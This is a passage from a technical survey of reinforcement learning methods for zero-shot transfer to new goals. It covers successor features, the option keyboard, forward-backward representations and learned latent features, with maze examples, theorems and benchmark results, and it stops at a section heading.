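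Alver and Precup recommend training each policy with a positive weight on one feature and negative weights on all the others. In the maze, a policy trained to seek water and avoid food turns right at B. If the agent adds this policy to its library, it goes left under GPI and gets the 0.18. Alver and Precup prove that n such policies are enough for all linear tasks with n features if transitions are deterministic and the agent can collect each feature without triggering the others. The proof also requires an undiscounted total reward, so a policy that collects the same items in 40 steps counts as equal to one that takes ten.

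One experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with two kinds of items and 17 tasks, in each of which at least one kind was worth collecting or neutral. Combining two policies, each trained to collect one kind and avoid the other, worked well on all 17 tasks, and adding three more policies made no difference. Combining two policies that were each trained to collect one kind, with no penalty for the other, failed when the agent had to avoid one kind.

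Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva also tried this basis in the four rooms, where it did poorly. They attribute this to discounting, which the proof does not cover. Their test tasks also had no negative weights, so being good at avoiding objects did not help an agent. A basis that works well for one range of goals can therefore work poorly for another, so the designer has to know roughly which goals to expect.

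### Changing the weights along the way

GPI uses the same w in every state. The option keyboard, which Barreto and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets the weights vary from state to state. A second, learned policy ω takes the current state as input and outputs a weight vector, and the agent applies GPI with that vector instead of the true w. The name comes from an analogy in which the stored policies are keys and each weight vector is a chord.

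This solves the maze case in which GPI earned only 4.05. Both stored policies turn left at B, and Y is worth 10. At A, ω can output a reward of 1 for X and 0 for everything else. These weights don't match the agent's actual goal, but they make it go left, since both policies would reach X that way. At B, ω can output the true rewards, so the agent turns right and reaches Y for a return of 8.1.

Changing the weights from state to state can also represent goals that no single w can. Alver and Precup trained agents to collect all items of one kind before collecting the other. The agents used Q-learning to learn which of five weight vectors to use in each state. Those with a basis of collect-and-avoid policies learned faster than those with the usual basis, and eventually did as well as a deep Q-learning agent trained directly on the task.

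The option keyboard's performance still depends on which policies it combines. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding a suitable set. The method starts with one policy, trained on equal weights, and trains ω to solve as many tasks as possible with it. It then checks the corner weights for tasks that the keyboard cannot yet solve optimally, learns a policy for one of them, and removes redundant policies. It repeats this process until no unsolved corner remains, at which point the keyboard can solve every linear task. Alegre and colleagues prove that the resulting set of policies is never larger than the coverage set. They report that it is considerably smaller in practice, and that the advantage over GPI-based methods grows with the number of features.

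The agent needs fewer base policies, but some of the learning moves to ω, which it has to train on many tasks before a new goal arrives. The 2025 paper argues that ω is easier to learn than a policy over ordinary actions because it can often output the same weights for many steps in a row.

### Computing every achievable prediction

All of these methods store a list of policies. *Successor Feature Sets* replaces the list with a set that covers all policies at once. For each state, the method computes every vector of discounted features that some policy could achieve from there. It works backwards from later states, as value iteration does:

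1. For each action, take the sets of the possible next states, average them by the probabilities of reaching those states, shrink the result by γ and add the current features.
2. Combine the sets for all actions and fill in the mixtures between them, since the agent can also choose at random.

In the maze, the set at X is the point (4, 0), and the set at Y is (0, 0). B has one portion of water, so turning left there gives (3.6, 1) and turning right gives (0, 1). The set at B is the line between these points. At A, going left multiplies every point on this line by 0.9, and going right gives (0.81, 2.43). The set at A is therefore a triangle whose corners correspond to the three routes in the earlier table. To find the best policy for new weights, the agent computes the value of each corner and picks the highest.

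The set includes going left and then right, even though no one trained an agent to do that. GPI can take such a route only if some stored policy makes the necessary choice at B. An agent can also use the set to imitate behavior. If a demonstration collects (2.025, 1.665) on average, the agent can check that this point lies inside the triangle and find a policy that matches it, such as tossing a coin to choose between two routes.

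The method needs an accurate model of the environment. The exact set can also grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The researchers therefore kept only the most extreme points in a limited number of directions, and tested the method on small problems, including an 18 × 18 grid. The errors stayed above zero in directions they had not chosen in advance, and shrank only when they stored more points.

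## One representation for every reward: successor measures and forward-backward learning

An agent with a library of policies handles new goals only as well as the library allows. A single neural network can replace the library if it takes a description of a policy as an extra input. It can then predict the successor features of a whole family of policies, including some the agent has never followed.

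### One function for a family of policies

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, proposed networks that learn one function ψ(s,a,z) instead of a separate ψ for each policy. The vector z stands for a policy. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) writes the definition as ψ(s,a,e(π)) = ψ^π(s,a), where e is any rule that turns a policy into a vector.

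A convenient rule is to describe a policy by the reward weights it serves. The policy for z is then the one that looks best when z is the goal:

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s,a,z)·z

In the maze with food and water, the policy for the hungry weights z = (1, 0.2) turns left at B, so ψ(A,left,z) is (3.24, 0.9). If food becomes harmful, z becomes (−1, 0.2), the policy turns right at B, and ψ(A,left,z) changes to (0, 0.9). The agent can therefore collect the water at B and avoid the food at X. It failed to do this with a library of one food-seeking and one water-seeking policy.

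To train the network, the agent draws a vector z at random, takes a stored transition from s to s′, and works out what π_z would do next. It then adjusts ψ to reduce an error that *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) gives as

[ ψ(s,a,z)·z − φ(s′)·z − γ ψ(s′,π_z(s′),z)·z ]²

This is the squared temporal-difference error in the value of π_z when z is the goal.

When a new task with weights w arrives, the agent finds w by regression, as before, and chooses a set C of policy vectors to evaluate:

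π(s) = argmaxₐ max_{z in C} ψ(s,a,z)·w

If C contains only w, the agent relies on the network's predictions for a policy it may never have been trained on. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to a universal value function, a network that takes the task as input and outputs values. If C contains the vectors used in training, the agent applies GPI to policies the network was trained on. According to *State2vec* (2019), this generalizes well across tasks but estimates the new task's values less accurately.

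The designer still has to choose the features φ before training, and the agent can only pursue rewards that are linear combinations of those features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid this by predicting future state visits directly and training a network to represent them compactly.

### The successor measure

A table of visits makes no sense for a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. The chance that the arm returns to exactly the same position is usually zero, so nearly every entry would be zero. It does make sense to ask how much time the arm will spend in a region. The successor measure M^π(s,a,X) answers this for any set X of state-action pairs:

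M^π(s,a,X) = Σₜ γᵗ × Pr( (sₜ,aₜ) is in X, starting with action a in s and following π )

When X is a single pair in a small maze, this is the successor representation with actions. The value of a policy is again the sum of the rewards at all pairs, weighted by these discounted visits.

A neural network can learn the successor measure M more easily relative to the distribution ρ of state-action pairs in the training data. The network learns a density m, defined by M = m × ρ. Suppose the maze data is split equally among X, Y and Z. For an agent that starts at A and always goes left, the discounted visits to X are 0.81, so the density there is 0.81 ÷ ⅓ = 2.43. Training requires only samples from ρ, not its probabilities. Some papers multiply the measure by 1 − γ so that it adds up to 1.

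### The forward-backward representation

Touati and Ollivier write the density as a product of two functions. The forward function F(s,a,z) outputs d numbers that summarise the future after action a in state s, if the agent then follows the policy for z. The backward function B(s′,a′) outputs d numbers that describe how to get to the pair (s′,a′). F and B form a forward-backward (FB) representation if two conditions hold for every z, s, a, s′ and a′:

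π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s,a,z)·z

M^{π_z}(s,a;s′,a′) = F(s,a,z)·B(s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′)

B does not take z as an input, so all the policies share it. Neither condition mentions a reward. Yet once they hold, the agent can find the best policy for any bounded reward function r by computing a single vector, the average over the data of reward times B:

z_r = E[ r(s,a) B(s,a) ]

The proof takes only a few lines. For any policy in the family, its value under r is

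Q_r^{π_z}(s,a) = Σ M^{π_z}(s,a;s′,a′) r(s′,a′)
= Σ F(s,a,z)·B(s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′) r(s′,a′)
= F(s,a,z)·Σ ρ(s′,a′) r(s′,a′) B(s′,a′)
= F(s,a,z)·z_r

where the sums run over all pairs (s′,a′). Now choose z = z_r. The value of the policy for z_r is F(s,a,z_r)·z_r, and by definition this policy takes the action with the largest F(s,a,z_r)·z_r. It therefore always takes the best action according to its own values. Such a policy satisfies the Bellman equation with the maximum, so it is optimal.

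The six-state maze makes this concrete. If only X, Y and Z ever carry reward, B can give each of them its own component, scaled so that z_r is simply the list of rewards (X, Y, Z). F then has to output the following numbers at A:

| Goal z_r | F(A,left,z) | F(A,right,z) | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 5) | (0.81, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.81) | 8.1 | 4.05 |
| (5, 0, 10) | (0.81, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.81) | 4.05 | 8.1 |
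| (0, 10, 5) | (0, 0.81, 0) | (0, 0, 0.81) | 8.1 | 4.05 |

The last row is the policy revaluation test that a single successor representation fails. Here, when the goal moves from X to Y, the prediction for going left also moves from X to Y, so the agent goes left and then right.

The definition is circular because F depends on the policy π_z, which depends on F. A solution is therefore called a fixed point. When the number of states and actions is finite, one solution gives B one component for every state-action pair, so that z is the reward function itself. F(s,a,z) is then the row of the successor representation for the policy that is optimal under z. This satisfies both conditions, but F contains the solution to every planning problem in the environment, so an exact representation requires all the planning to be done during training.

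### The training loop

Touati and Ollivier's agent learns F and B together, as two neural networks. Each round has the following steps:

1. Draw a random z, let the agent act in the environment, mostly by its current policy for z, and store the transitions. An existing record of someone else's behavior will also do.
2. From the stored data, draw a batch of transitions from (s,a) to s₁, a separate batch of pairs (s′,a′), and a batch of new random vectors z.
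3. For each z, find the action a₁ that the current policy for z would take in s₁.
4. Adjust F and B to reduce the loss below.
5. Move a slowly changing copy of each network, written F̄ and B̄, a little towards the current one.

The loss comes from the recursion for expected visits:

½ [ F(s,a,z)·B(s′,a′) − γ F̄(s₁,a₁,z)·B̄(s′,a′) ]² − F(s,a,z)·B(s,a)

The squared term pulls each prediction towards γ times the prediction one step later. The last term raises the prediction for the agent's current state-action pair. Adding a 1 whenever (s,a) equals (s′,a′) instead would not work in a continuous space, because two separate samples almost never coincide. A further penalty keeps the components of B uncorrelated and equal in size, because otherwise B could grow while F shrank without changing their product.

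One stored transition can train many policies. Suppose the agent has stored a step from A to B. If the random vector is (10, 0, 5), the policy in step 3 turns left at B, and the prediction for going left at A moves towards X. If the vector is (0, 10, 5), the same transition moves the prediction towards Y. Drawing more vectors takes more computation but no more experience. Every transition is also useful because it shows which state the agent reached, whereas an agent learning from a rare reward learns nothing from most of its steps.

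The FB loss contains no reward, and training requires no specified set of tasks. But each random z corresponds to some reward, which π_z is trained to maximise. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish two kinds of training. Reward-free methods predict the consequences of a policy without any maximisation, as when learning the successor representation of a fixed policy. Pseudo reward-free methods, including FB, train on random rewards that carry no information about later tasks. They also call FB compositional because it computes values by combining predictions with a reward, while a direct method such as a universal value function outputs values without that step.

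### Giving the agent a reward

After training, the agent needs only z_r. If the goal is to reach a known pair (s,a), z_r is B(s,a). To make the agent avoid a place on the way, one subtracts a multiple of B for that place. To send it to the nearer of two targets, one adds their B vectors. The best values for reaching either target are not the sum of the best values for each, so adding the vectors works only because F takes the combined vector as an input and can switch to a different policy.

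If the reward is a known formula, the agent can average r·B over its stored data. If it has to learn the reward from experience, it must average over the same distribution ρ as in training. Suppose the training data contained X, Y and Z equally often, and their new rewards are 0, 10 and 12. If the agent now collects half its samples at Y and a quarter at each of the others, its average counts Y as 15 and Z as 9, so it heads for Y instead of Z. Touati and Ollivier correct for this with a matrix that compares how B varies in the two sets of data. Here it turns 15 back into 10 and 9 into 12. Averaging over N samples also leaves random errors. The term for them in the guarantee is proportional to √(d/N), so a larger d needs more reward samples.

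Di Ventura and colleagues define zero-shot reinforcement learning as finding a good policy for a new reward with no further training, no planning and no substantial computation. They note that nobody has said how much computation is substantial, and propose a strict standard, "instant extraction", in which the computation does not grow with the number of policies in the agent's representation. FB meets this standard because the agent computes one vector and feeds it to F. GPI over a library does not, because each decision compares all the stored policies. An FB agent can still use GPI if z_r lies far from the vectors it trained on. The best value for a reward r is the largest F(s,a,z)·z_r over all z, so the agent can search a set of training vectors instead of relying on F at an unfamiliar one.

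### Errors and the size of d

In practice F and B are never exact. Touati and Ollivier prove that if F·B differs from the true density by at most ε, on average over the data and for every starting pair, the policy for z_r loses at most

3ε × (largest size of the reward) / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy. To see how demanding this is, suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9. The predicted visits from any pair add up to 10, so an error of one percent is ε = 0.1, and the agent can lose at most 3 out of a possible 20. With γ = 0.99 the visits add up to 100, one percent is ε = 1, and the bound is 300, although no policy could lose more than 200. Over long horizons the guarantee needs predictions accurate to well under one percent.

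F also has to change abruptly as the reward changes. In the maze, suppose the reward at X is 10 and the reward at Y rises from 9.9 to 10.1. The value of going left from A barely changes, from 8.1 to 8.18, but the 0.81 in F(A,left,z) jumps from X to Y. Touati and Ollivier note that this discontinuity complicates their proofs. It presumably also makes F harder for neural networks to learn, since they tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

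The number of components, d, limits which goals the agent can tell apart. The agent treats a reward that is uncorrelated with every component of B as if it were zero. More generally, if B is fixed and F is learned perfectly, the agent's policy is optimal for the closest reward in the span of B. Successor features are similarly limited to rewards in the span of φ, and F is the successor features of B, up to a linear change of scale. The main advantage over successor features is that the network learns B from the dynamics. If a designer knows that the reward will depend only on certain properties, such as colour and form, B can take those as its input, and with enough components the agent can optimize any reward that is a function of them. That would include the rewards for orange boxes and blue triangles that linear weights could not represent.

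When d is small, the learned values locate the goal less precisely. In a grid of four rooms, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its target, while the values were much sharper with d = 75. Touati and Ollivier expect this because the best approximation with few components keeps the broad, long-range structure of the environment and drops local detail. They found that about 100 components were enough to navigate Ms. Pacman from the screen image.

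Two components (d = 2) are enough for some goals. For example, an agent on a ring of 100 squares can step left, step right or stay. Let B(s′) be the point on the unit circle at the angle of square s′, and F(s,a,z) the point at the angle of the square the agent would move to. Their product is the cosine of the angle between the two squares, so it is larger when they are closer. The agent therefore takes the shorter way to any target. But the products are not predicted visits, because they are negative for squares on the far side of the ring. This representation gives the right policies for reaching single squares without satisfying the definition, and Touati and Ollivier cannot show that training would find anything like it.

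### Which policies the predictions describe

Predictions still depend on a policy when F takes z as an input. F(s,a,z) describes what happens if the agent follows π_z, and it is wrong for any other policy. The agent has the right prediction for a new goal because the family contains a policy for that goal, and F was trained in advance to predict that policy's consequences. F gives no prediction for an agent that tosses a coin at every junction, unless some z produces that behavior.

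The predictions also depend on the environment that produced the training data. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the quality of an FB representation depends on d and on how well the data cover the environment. If the agent never visited Y, it cannot include Y in F or B. If going left from B starts to lead to Z, F(A,left,z) becomes out of date for every z whose policy goes left at B. A single successor representation has one such row to correct, but an FB agent has one for each of these policies.

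### Can an exact representation exist?

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, question whether an agent can learn an FB representation. Touati and Ollivier had shown that exact F and B exist if the dimension d of their vectors is at least the number of state-action pairs, and Zheng and colleagues prove that d cannot be smaller. The successor measure of any policy, written as a matrix, is a multiple of (I − γP^π)⁻¹. This matrix is invertible, so it has as many independent rows as there are state-action pairs, while the product of F and B has at most d.

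The maze has eight state-action pairs, so an exact representation for all rewards needs d = 8. A world with 1,000 states and four actions needs d = 4,000. A continuous world needs infinite d, so no neural network, however large, can represent its F and B exactly.

With a smaller d, the agent can't distinguish some rewards from no reward at all. Suppose B describes X, Y and Z with two components instead of three, as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Suppose also that the three places appear equally often in the data. A reward of −1 at X, −1 at Y and 2 at Z then gives z_r = (0, 0). The agent predicts a value of zero for every action, so it has no reason to go right, which has a true value of 1.62. If all the rewards are a thousand times larger, the predictions are still zero and the error is 1,620. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large.

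The error can be arbitrarily large because the rewards can be. Multiplying every reward by a thousand also multiplies the error by a thousand, but it doesn't change the best policy. The more serious problem is that the agent cannot distinguish a reward like the one in the example from no reward. How often this matters depends on the goals the agent is given. The example reward is unusual, but a reward at a single square of a large grid is ordinary, and a small d blurred rewards of that kind in the four rooms.

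Zheng and colleagues' other objection is that a convergence argument for the successor representation fails for FB. When an agent learns the successor representation of one fixed policy, each round of updates with exact transitions multiplies the distance between any two sets of guesses by at most γ, so all starting guesses converge on the same answer. In FB, applying the same rotation to the vectors F and B leaves all their products unchanged but changes the products F·z, and with them the policies. Two sets of guesses can therefore agree on every prediction before an update and differ after it.

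The proof does not show that training fails, and Zheng and colleagues describe convergence as an open problem. They also tested the FB agent on a problem with three states and three actions, where d = 9 was large enough for an exact solution. After 100,000 training steps, the agent's predictions still had an error of about 0.04, and its policies differed measurably from the optimal ones. A simplified version of the method reached errors below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps. However, its task was easier because it learned the consequences of only one policy, without the jumps that F has to make when z changes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods aim at different solutions, so the comparison shows that the simplified version is stable but only suggests that the circular definition causes FB's errors.

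### One-step FB

Zheng and colleagues' simplified method, one-step FB, drops z from the forward function, leaving F(s,a). In the loss, it replaces π_z's action at the next state with the action recorded in the data. F and B then predict visits for only the policy that produced the data. This target stays fixed as the agent learns, so training becomes an ordinary regression. The agent computes z_r as before and prefers actions with a large F(s,a)·z_r.

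F(s,a)·z_r is the value of the data-producing policy under the new reward, so the agent makes one round of policy improvement on that policy. One-step FB is a compressed successor representation of one policy, with a second network trained to choose actions for any z. It has the same weakness as a successor representation learned from the same data. If the data come from an agent that tosses a coin at each junction of the maze, one-step FB undervalues the left branch and can miss the route to Y that an exact FB agent would find. Zheng and colleagues say that their method loses the guarantee of an optimal policy for every reward.

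They nevertheless report that one-step FB improves performance on new rewards by 24 percent on average over ten groups of simulated control tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, they put its average performance at 1.4 times FB's. The largest gain was in a group of tasks with a four-legged robot, and one-step FB did worse than FB in two groups. The result fits the theory, since a guarantee that holds only for exact representations is of little use to an agent that cannot learn one. It does not show that one round of improvement is enough in general. If the data come from a poor policy and the new goal requires several good decisions in a row, the one-step agent will fail where a well-trained FB agent would not.

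### Is it a world model?

Touati and Ollivier describe their representation as "akin to a model of the environment, without synthesizing state trajectories". They consider it simpler to learn than a world model, which must generate accurate sequences of states and still leaves the agent to plan for each new reward. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict them in *General agents contain world models*, arguing that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained.

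By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean an approximation of the one-step dynamics P(s′|s,a) with a limited error. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its dynamics don't change, and the agent can get from every state to every other.
- The agent observes the state fully and acts by a fixed, non-random rule that depends on its goal and on what has happened so far.
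- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, with n greater than 1, or a choice between several such sequences. A subgoal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, one can work out the dynamics from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

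√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of the transition. The method offers the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose one asks it to try an action ten times and either to reach s′ at most three times or to reach it more than three times. A competent agent commits itself to the likelier outcome. By moving the threshold and watching when the choice flips, one learns roughly how probable s′ is.

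For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with δ = 0 needs goals of 51 subgoals to bring the error down to 0.1, and an agent with δ = 0.5 needs 101. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the error bound for δ = 0 at 51 subgoals is 0.02, so the agent could perform this well without knowing that the transition is possible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the argument to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and its proof uses a narrower range of goals.

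The theorem does not apply directly to an FB agent. The agent's policy for z depends only on the current state, so it can't pursue "first X, then Y" unless the state records whether it has already been to X. The theorem also assumes a finite environment, while Touati and Ollivier designed the method for continuous ones. But an observer could still learn about the environment from an exact FB agent's choices in much the same way. In the maze with Y = 0 and Z = 5, the agent at A switches from going right to going left when the reward at X passes 5. If going left from B led to X only half the time, and otherwise to Y, it would switch at 10. An observer could find this probability by changing the rewards and watching the agent's first move.

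A more direct way to recover the dynamics is to compute the successor measure of any policy in the family from an exact F and B, then invert that matrix, as with the successor representation over state-action pairs. An exact FB representation therefore contains a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, although the agent never uses it to simulate anything. Touati and Ollivier's claim is about what the agent has to compute, so it is compatible with Richens and colleagues' claim about what information the agent's behavior contains.

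With a small d, the inversion fails because the matrix has too few independent rows. The agent may still know which regions it can reach and which routes lead there, but it has lost some information about what happens from one step to the next. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses "world model" for many kinds of learned model and does not require one to capture every aspect of the environment. Even a small FB representation qualifies by that standard, though stricter definitions might exclude it. It is less useful than a one-step model when a route is blocked, because the agent has to retrain F for every goal whose route went that way.

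## What to predict: observations, hand-chosen features or learned latent states

The choice of features φ in successor features, or of the backward function B in an FB representation, limits which rewards an agent can tell apart and what it can learn about its world.

An agent can predict its raw observations, such as camera images. Nobody then has to choose features, and the agent can in principle pursue any goal that shows up in the image. But it also has to predict irrelevant detail. Suppose a 64 × 64 image shows a coin that covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels and a flickering television that covers 1,024. Predicting the coin correctly barely reduces the average error over pixels, so a network trained to minimise that error may use most of its capacity on flicker that no action affects.

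Hand-chosen features remove the flicker in raw observations, but they also make some goals impossible to express, sometimes even when they describe the state completely. Suppose an agent in an empty room has its coordinates (x, y) as features. A reward of the form ax + by grows in one direction, so the best place is at a wall or in a corner, and no weights a and b will send the agent to the middle of the room.

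The agent can also learn what to predict. It computes a latent state, a list of numbers φ(s), from its observation and learns to predict the next latent state. It can then ignore the television, and nobody has to list the goals in advance. But training now changes the target as well as the prediction. If φ is (0, 0) for all six states of the maze, the agent can predict the next latent state perfectly, but every reward it computes from φ is zero. Researchers call this collapse.

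### Learning features without rewards

Several methods learn φ from recorded transitions alone. An autoencoder compresses the state into φ(s) and trains a second network to reconstruct the state from φ(s). The features keep whatever helps reconstruction, so this method has the same weakness as predicting raw observations.

Laplacian features are similar for states that follow each other. The agent minimises the average of

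‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖²

over recorded steps from s to s′, plus a penalty that keeps the components of φ uncorrelated and equal in size. Without the penalty, φ would collapse. On the ring of squares discussed earlier, this produces the two features that were enough to reach any square. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, note that the trick extends to grids. If the opposite edges of a 100 × 100 grid are joined, four features are enough to reach any of its 10,000 squares.

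Contrastive learning trains features to be similar for states that lie close together on the same recorded path and different for randomly chosen states. Touati and colleagues show that this approximately compresses the successor measure of the policy that collected the data. The forward-backward (FB) representation does the same for a whole family of policies. It needs no separate safeguard against collapse to zero, because F = B = 0 would wrongly predict that the agent never visits any state.

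The number of features needed depends on whether they compress one-step transitions or long-run visits. Consider an agent that steps left or right at random on a ring of 100 squares. One pattern of values rises and falls once around the ring, and another does so ten times. Averaging over the agent's next step multiplies the slow pattern by 0.998 and the fast one by 0.81, so a model of single steps needs both. The successor representation with γ = 0.99 multiplies them by about 84 and 5. A few slow patterns therefore account for most of the long-run predictions, and keeping only a small number of features d loses less than it would for one-step transitions. Touati and colleagues suggest that this is why features from long-run visits did better in their experiments than features from one-step transitions.

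### The first broad comparison

Those experiments compared FB with ten versions of successor features that differed in how they learned φ. The tests covered 13 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. The researchers repeated them on three sets of transitions, each recorded by a different exploration algorithm. They trained the agents without reward, then gave them 10,000 reward samples per task or, in the maze, just the goal. They scored each agent as a percentage of what a conventional agent achieved when trained on the same data with that task's rewards.

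FB reached 81 percent on average, and 85 percent on data from the exploration algorithm RND. Laplacian features came second with 74 percent. The other methods worked in some environments and failed in others. On the four-legged robot, even features from an untrained random network did well, so doing well there is weak evidence that a method is good. In the maze, none of the methods that learn an encoder by reconstruction or one-step prediction found good policies. Touati and colleagues think this is because the state was already the pair (x, y), so the encoders had nothing to improve, even though successor features cannot reach arbitrary goals with (x, y) as features.

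The 85 percent is relative to what the recorded data allowed, and on some data the conventional agent also did poorly. All the environments were deterministic and fairly small. Still, the result showed that an agent could achieve most of the conventional agent's performance without knowing its task in advance, and that whether it did so depended on the choice of features.

### Preventing collapse in latent prediction

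Latent prediction did not stand out in that comparison, but later researchers improved it. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn a family of policies without reward and later retrieve one for a given task. Its method, RLDP, learns to predict the next five latent states from the current one and the recorded actions. It then freezes the features φ and learns successor features for them.

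A common safeguard against collapse is to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of φ. Jajoo and colleagues found that this prevented total collapse, but the features of different states still grew more alike during training. That shrinks the range of rewards the features can express. They therefore give every φ(s) the same length, √d, and add the penalty

λ ‖ E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ] − I ‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. With two features and φ(s) = (1, 1) in every state, the average of φφᵀ has a 1 in all four places. Subtracting I leaves two 1s, so the penalty is 2λ. It is zero only when the components are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. A weight of λ = 0.01 was enough to stop the features from growing alike.

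On 16 control tasks with a maximum score of about 1,000, RLDP averaged 586 and FB 576, while features from an untrained network averaged 170. RLDP and FB differed much more on individual tasks. FB scored 977 to RLDP's 493 when the walker had to do flips, but RLDP scored 733 to FB's 567 when the four-legged robot had to jump. With four runs per method, the experiment gives no reason to prefer either one overall.

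Jajoo and colleagues expected RLDP to have an advantage on data that cover few of the possible actions. FB learns its features while predicting what its own policies would do, and those policies may choose actions missing from the data. RLDP's features depend only on recorded actions. RLDP beat the other methods in five of six tasks with narrow data.

### Predicting many steps and many policies

RLDP's latent predictions cover a few steps under whatever actions the data contain. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent to predict its latent states over the long run, for every policy in its family. It also uses two encoders, one for control, written h(s) here, and the other, φ(s), for expressing goals. For example, a robot moving through a building needs to know its joint angles and speeds to walk, but its goals may depend only on which room it is in.

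A predictor T takes h(s), an action and the task vector z, which encodes a reward and selects the policy trained for it. Training reduces

‖ T(h(s),a,z) − φ(s′) − γ T(h(s′),a′,z) ‖²

where a′ is the action the policy for z would choose in s′, and the last two terms come from slowly changing copies. This is the temporal-difference error for successor features, so T(h(s),a,z) learns to be ψ(s,a,z), but here the agent also learns h by reducing the same error. It learns φ with a second predictor that works the other way round, from φ(s) to future values of h. The policy for z picks the action with the largest T(h(s),a,z)·z.

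Bagatella and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the algorithm can't collapse. They assume that the predictors are linear and always the best possible for the current encoders. The remaining prediction error is then uncorrelated with every component of h, because otherwise a better predictor could use the correlation to reduce it. Each training step moves h in proportion to this error, so in the limit of small steps the sizes and correlations of h's components never change. Components that start out uncorrelated and equal in size stay that way. The same holds for φ. Real networks don't meet these conditions, and the practical algorithm also penalizes correlated features.

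A further result, that the encoders learn a compressed successor measure, assumes that every transition is as likely as its reverse, which is false for anything with momentum.

Bagatella and colleagues tested eight methods on 65 tasks. The control tasks have a maximum return of 1,000 and come with varied data. In the navigation and manipulation tasks, the score is the percentage of goals reached, and the data cover fewer situations.

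| Tasks and input | Laplacian | FB | RLDP | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, body sensors | 591 | 648 | 610 | 661 |
| Control, camera images | 293 | 456 | 526 | 629 |
| Navigation and manipulation, body sensors | 15 | 39 | 27 | 38 |
| Navigation and manipulation, camera images | 31 | 40 | 39 | 41 |

TD-JEPA clearly beat FB in control from images, where it nearly matched its own score with body sensors while FB's score fell by almost a third. In the other rows, the two scored about the same. FB did much better than RLDP in the third row, even though those data are narrow, so RLDP's advantage on narrow data may be specific to the tasks that Jajoo and colleagues chose.

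The comparison used the same network design for every method and tuned each to a similar extent. Under these conditions, some older image-based methods scored 1.3 to 2.4 times what earlier papers had reported. Some of the differences between published results therefore come from networks and tuning rather than the choice of what to predict.

Two of the other methods predicted latent states under the policy that had collected the data, either one step or many steps ahead. In control from images, the one-step variant scored 514 and the many-step variant 582, compared with 629 for TD-JEPA. The many-step variant matched TD-JEPA in navigation and manipulation from images, where the data came from competent behavior. On average, methods did better when they predicted latent states under the policies that the agent would later use. A version of TD-JEPA with a single encoder did nearly as well as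 the version with two.

Which features work best also depends on the recorded data. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested five sets of features, including one from a method called ICVF. When they used ordinary regression to find the task vector, an ant-like robot in a large maze reached 56 percent of its goals with ICVF features, 52 percent with FB and 51 percent with TD-JEPA. With different recordings from the same maze, FB still reached 52 percent, but TD-JEPA dropped to 39 percent and ICVF to 6 percent.

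### Which features are best in theory

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* analyzes mathematically which d features give the highest expected return on three kinds of random task: a random reward for every state and action, a single random goal, and several random goals whose rewards differ in size and sign. It assumes that the agent is heavily penalized for departing from a reference policy π₀, such as the one that collected the data.

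The answer is the same for all three kinds of task. The best features are the reward functions for which the choice of action matters most, relative to the size of the reward. A reward of 1 everywhere is useless as a feature because every action is equally good. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, the best features are the leading eigenvectors of

M + M*

where M is the successor representation of π₀ over state-action pairs and M* is the same quantity for the process run backwards in time. An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and the leading ones have the largest numbers. They are broad patterns, like the slow waves on the ring.

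Laplacian features come from a similar calculation in a different order. They add the one-step matrix I − γP^π₀ to its time-reversed version and then take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, whereas the calculation for the optimal features inverts the matrix before adding. The two agree if every transition is as common backwards as forwards, as in a random walk on the ring. They generally differ for a moving robot, which cannot reverse its velocity in a single step. FB compresses M, so its features also come close to the optimal ones without matching them. Being close to optimal may explain why FB and Laplacian features did best in the 2023 comparison.

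When γ is small, the best features instead capture fine local differences. At γ = 0 the agent only has to know which action gives the most immediate reward, and broad patterns don't help. So features that work well for a distant goal can work poorly for a near one.

The result applies to agents that make roughly one small improvement on π₀, while FB is meant to learn policies far from the one that collected its data. The paper also gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features.

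### When an observation does not determine the state

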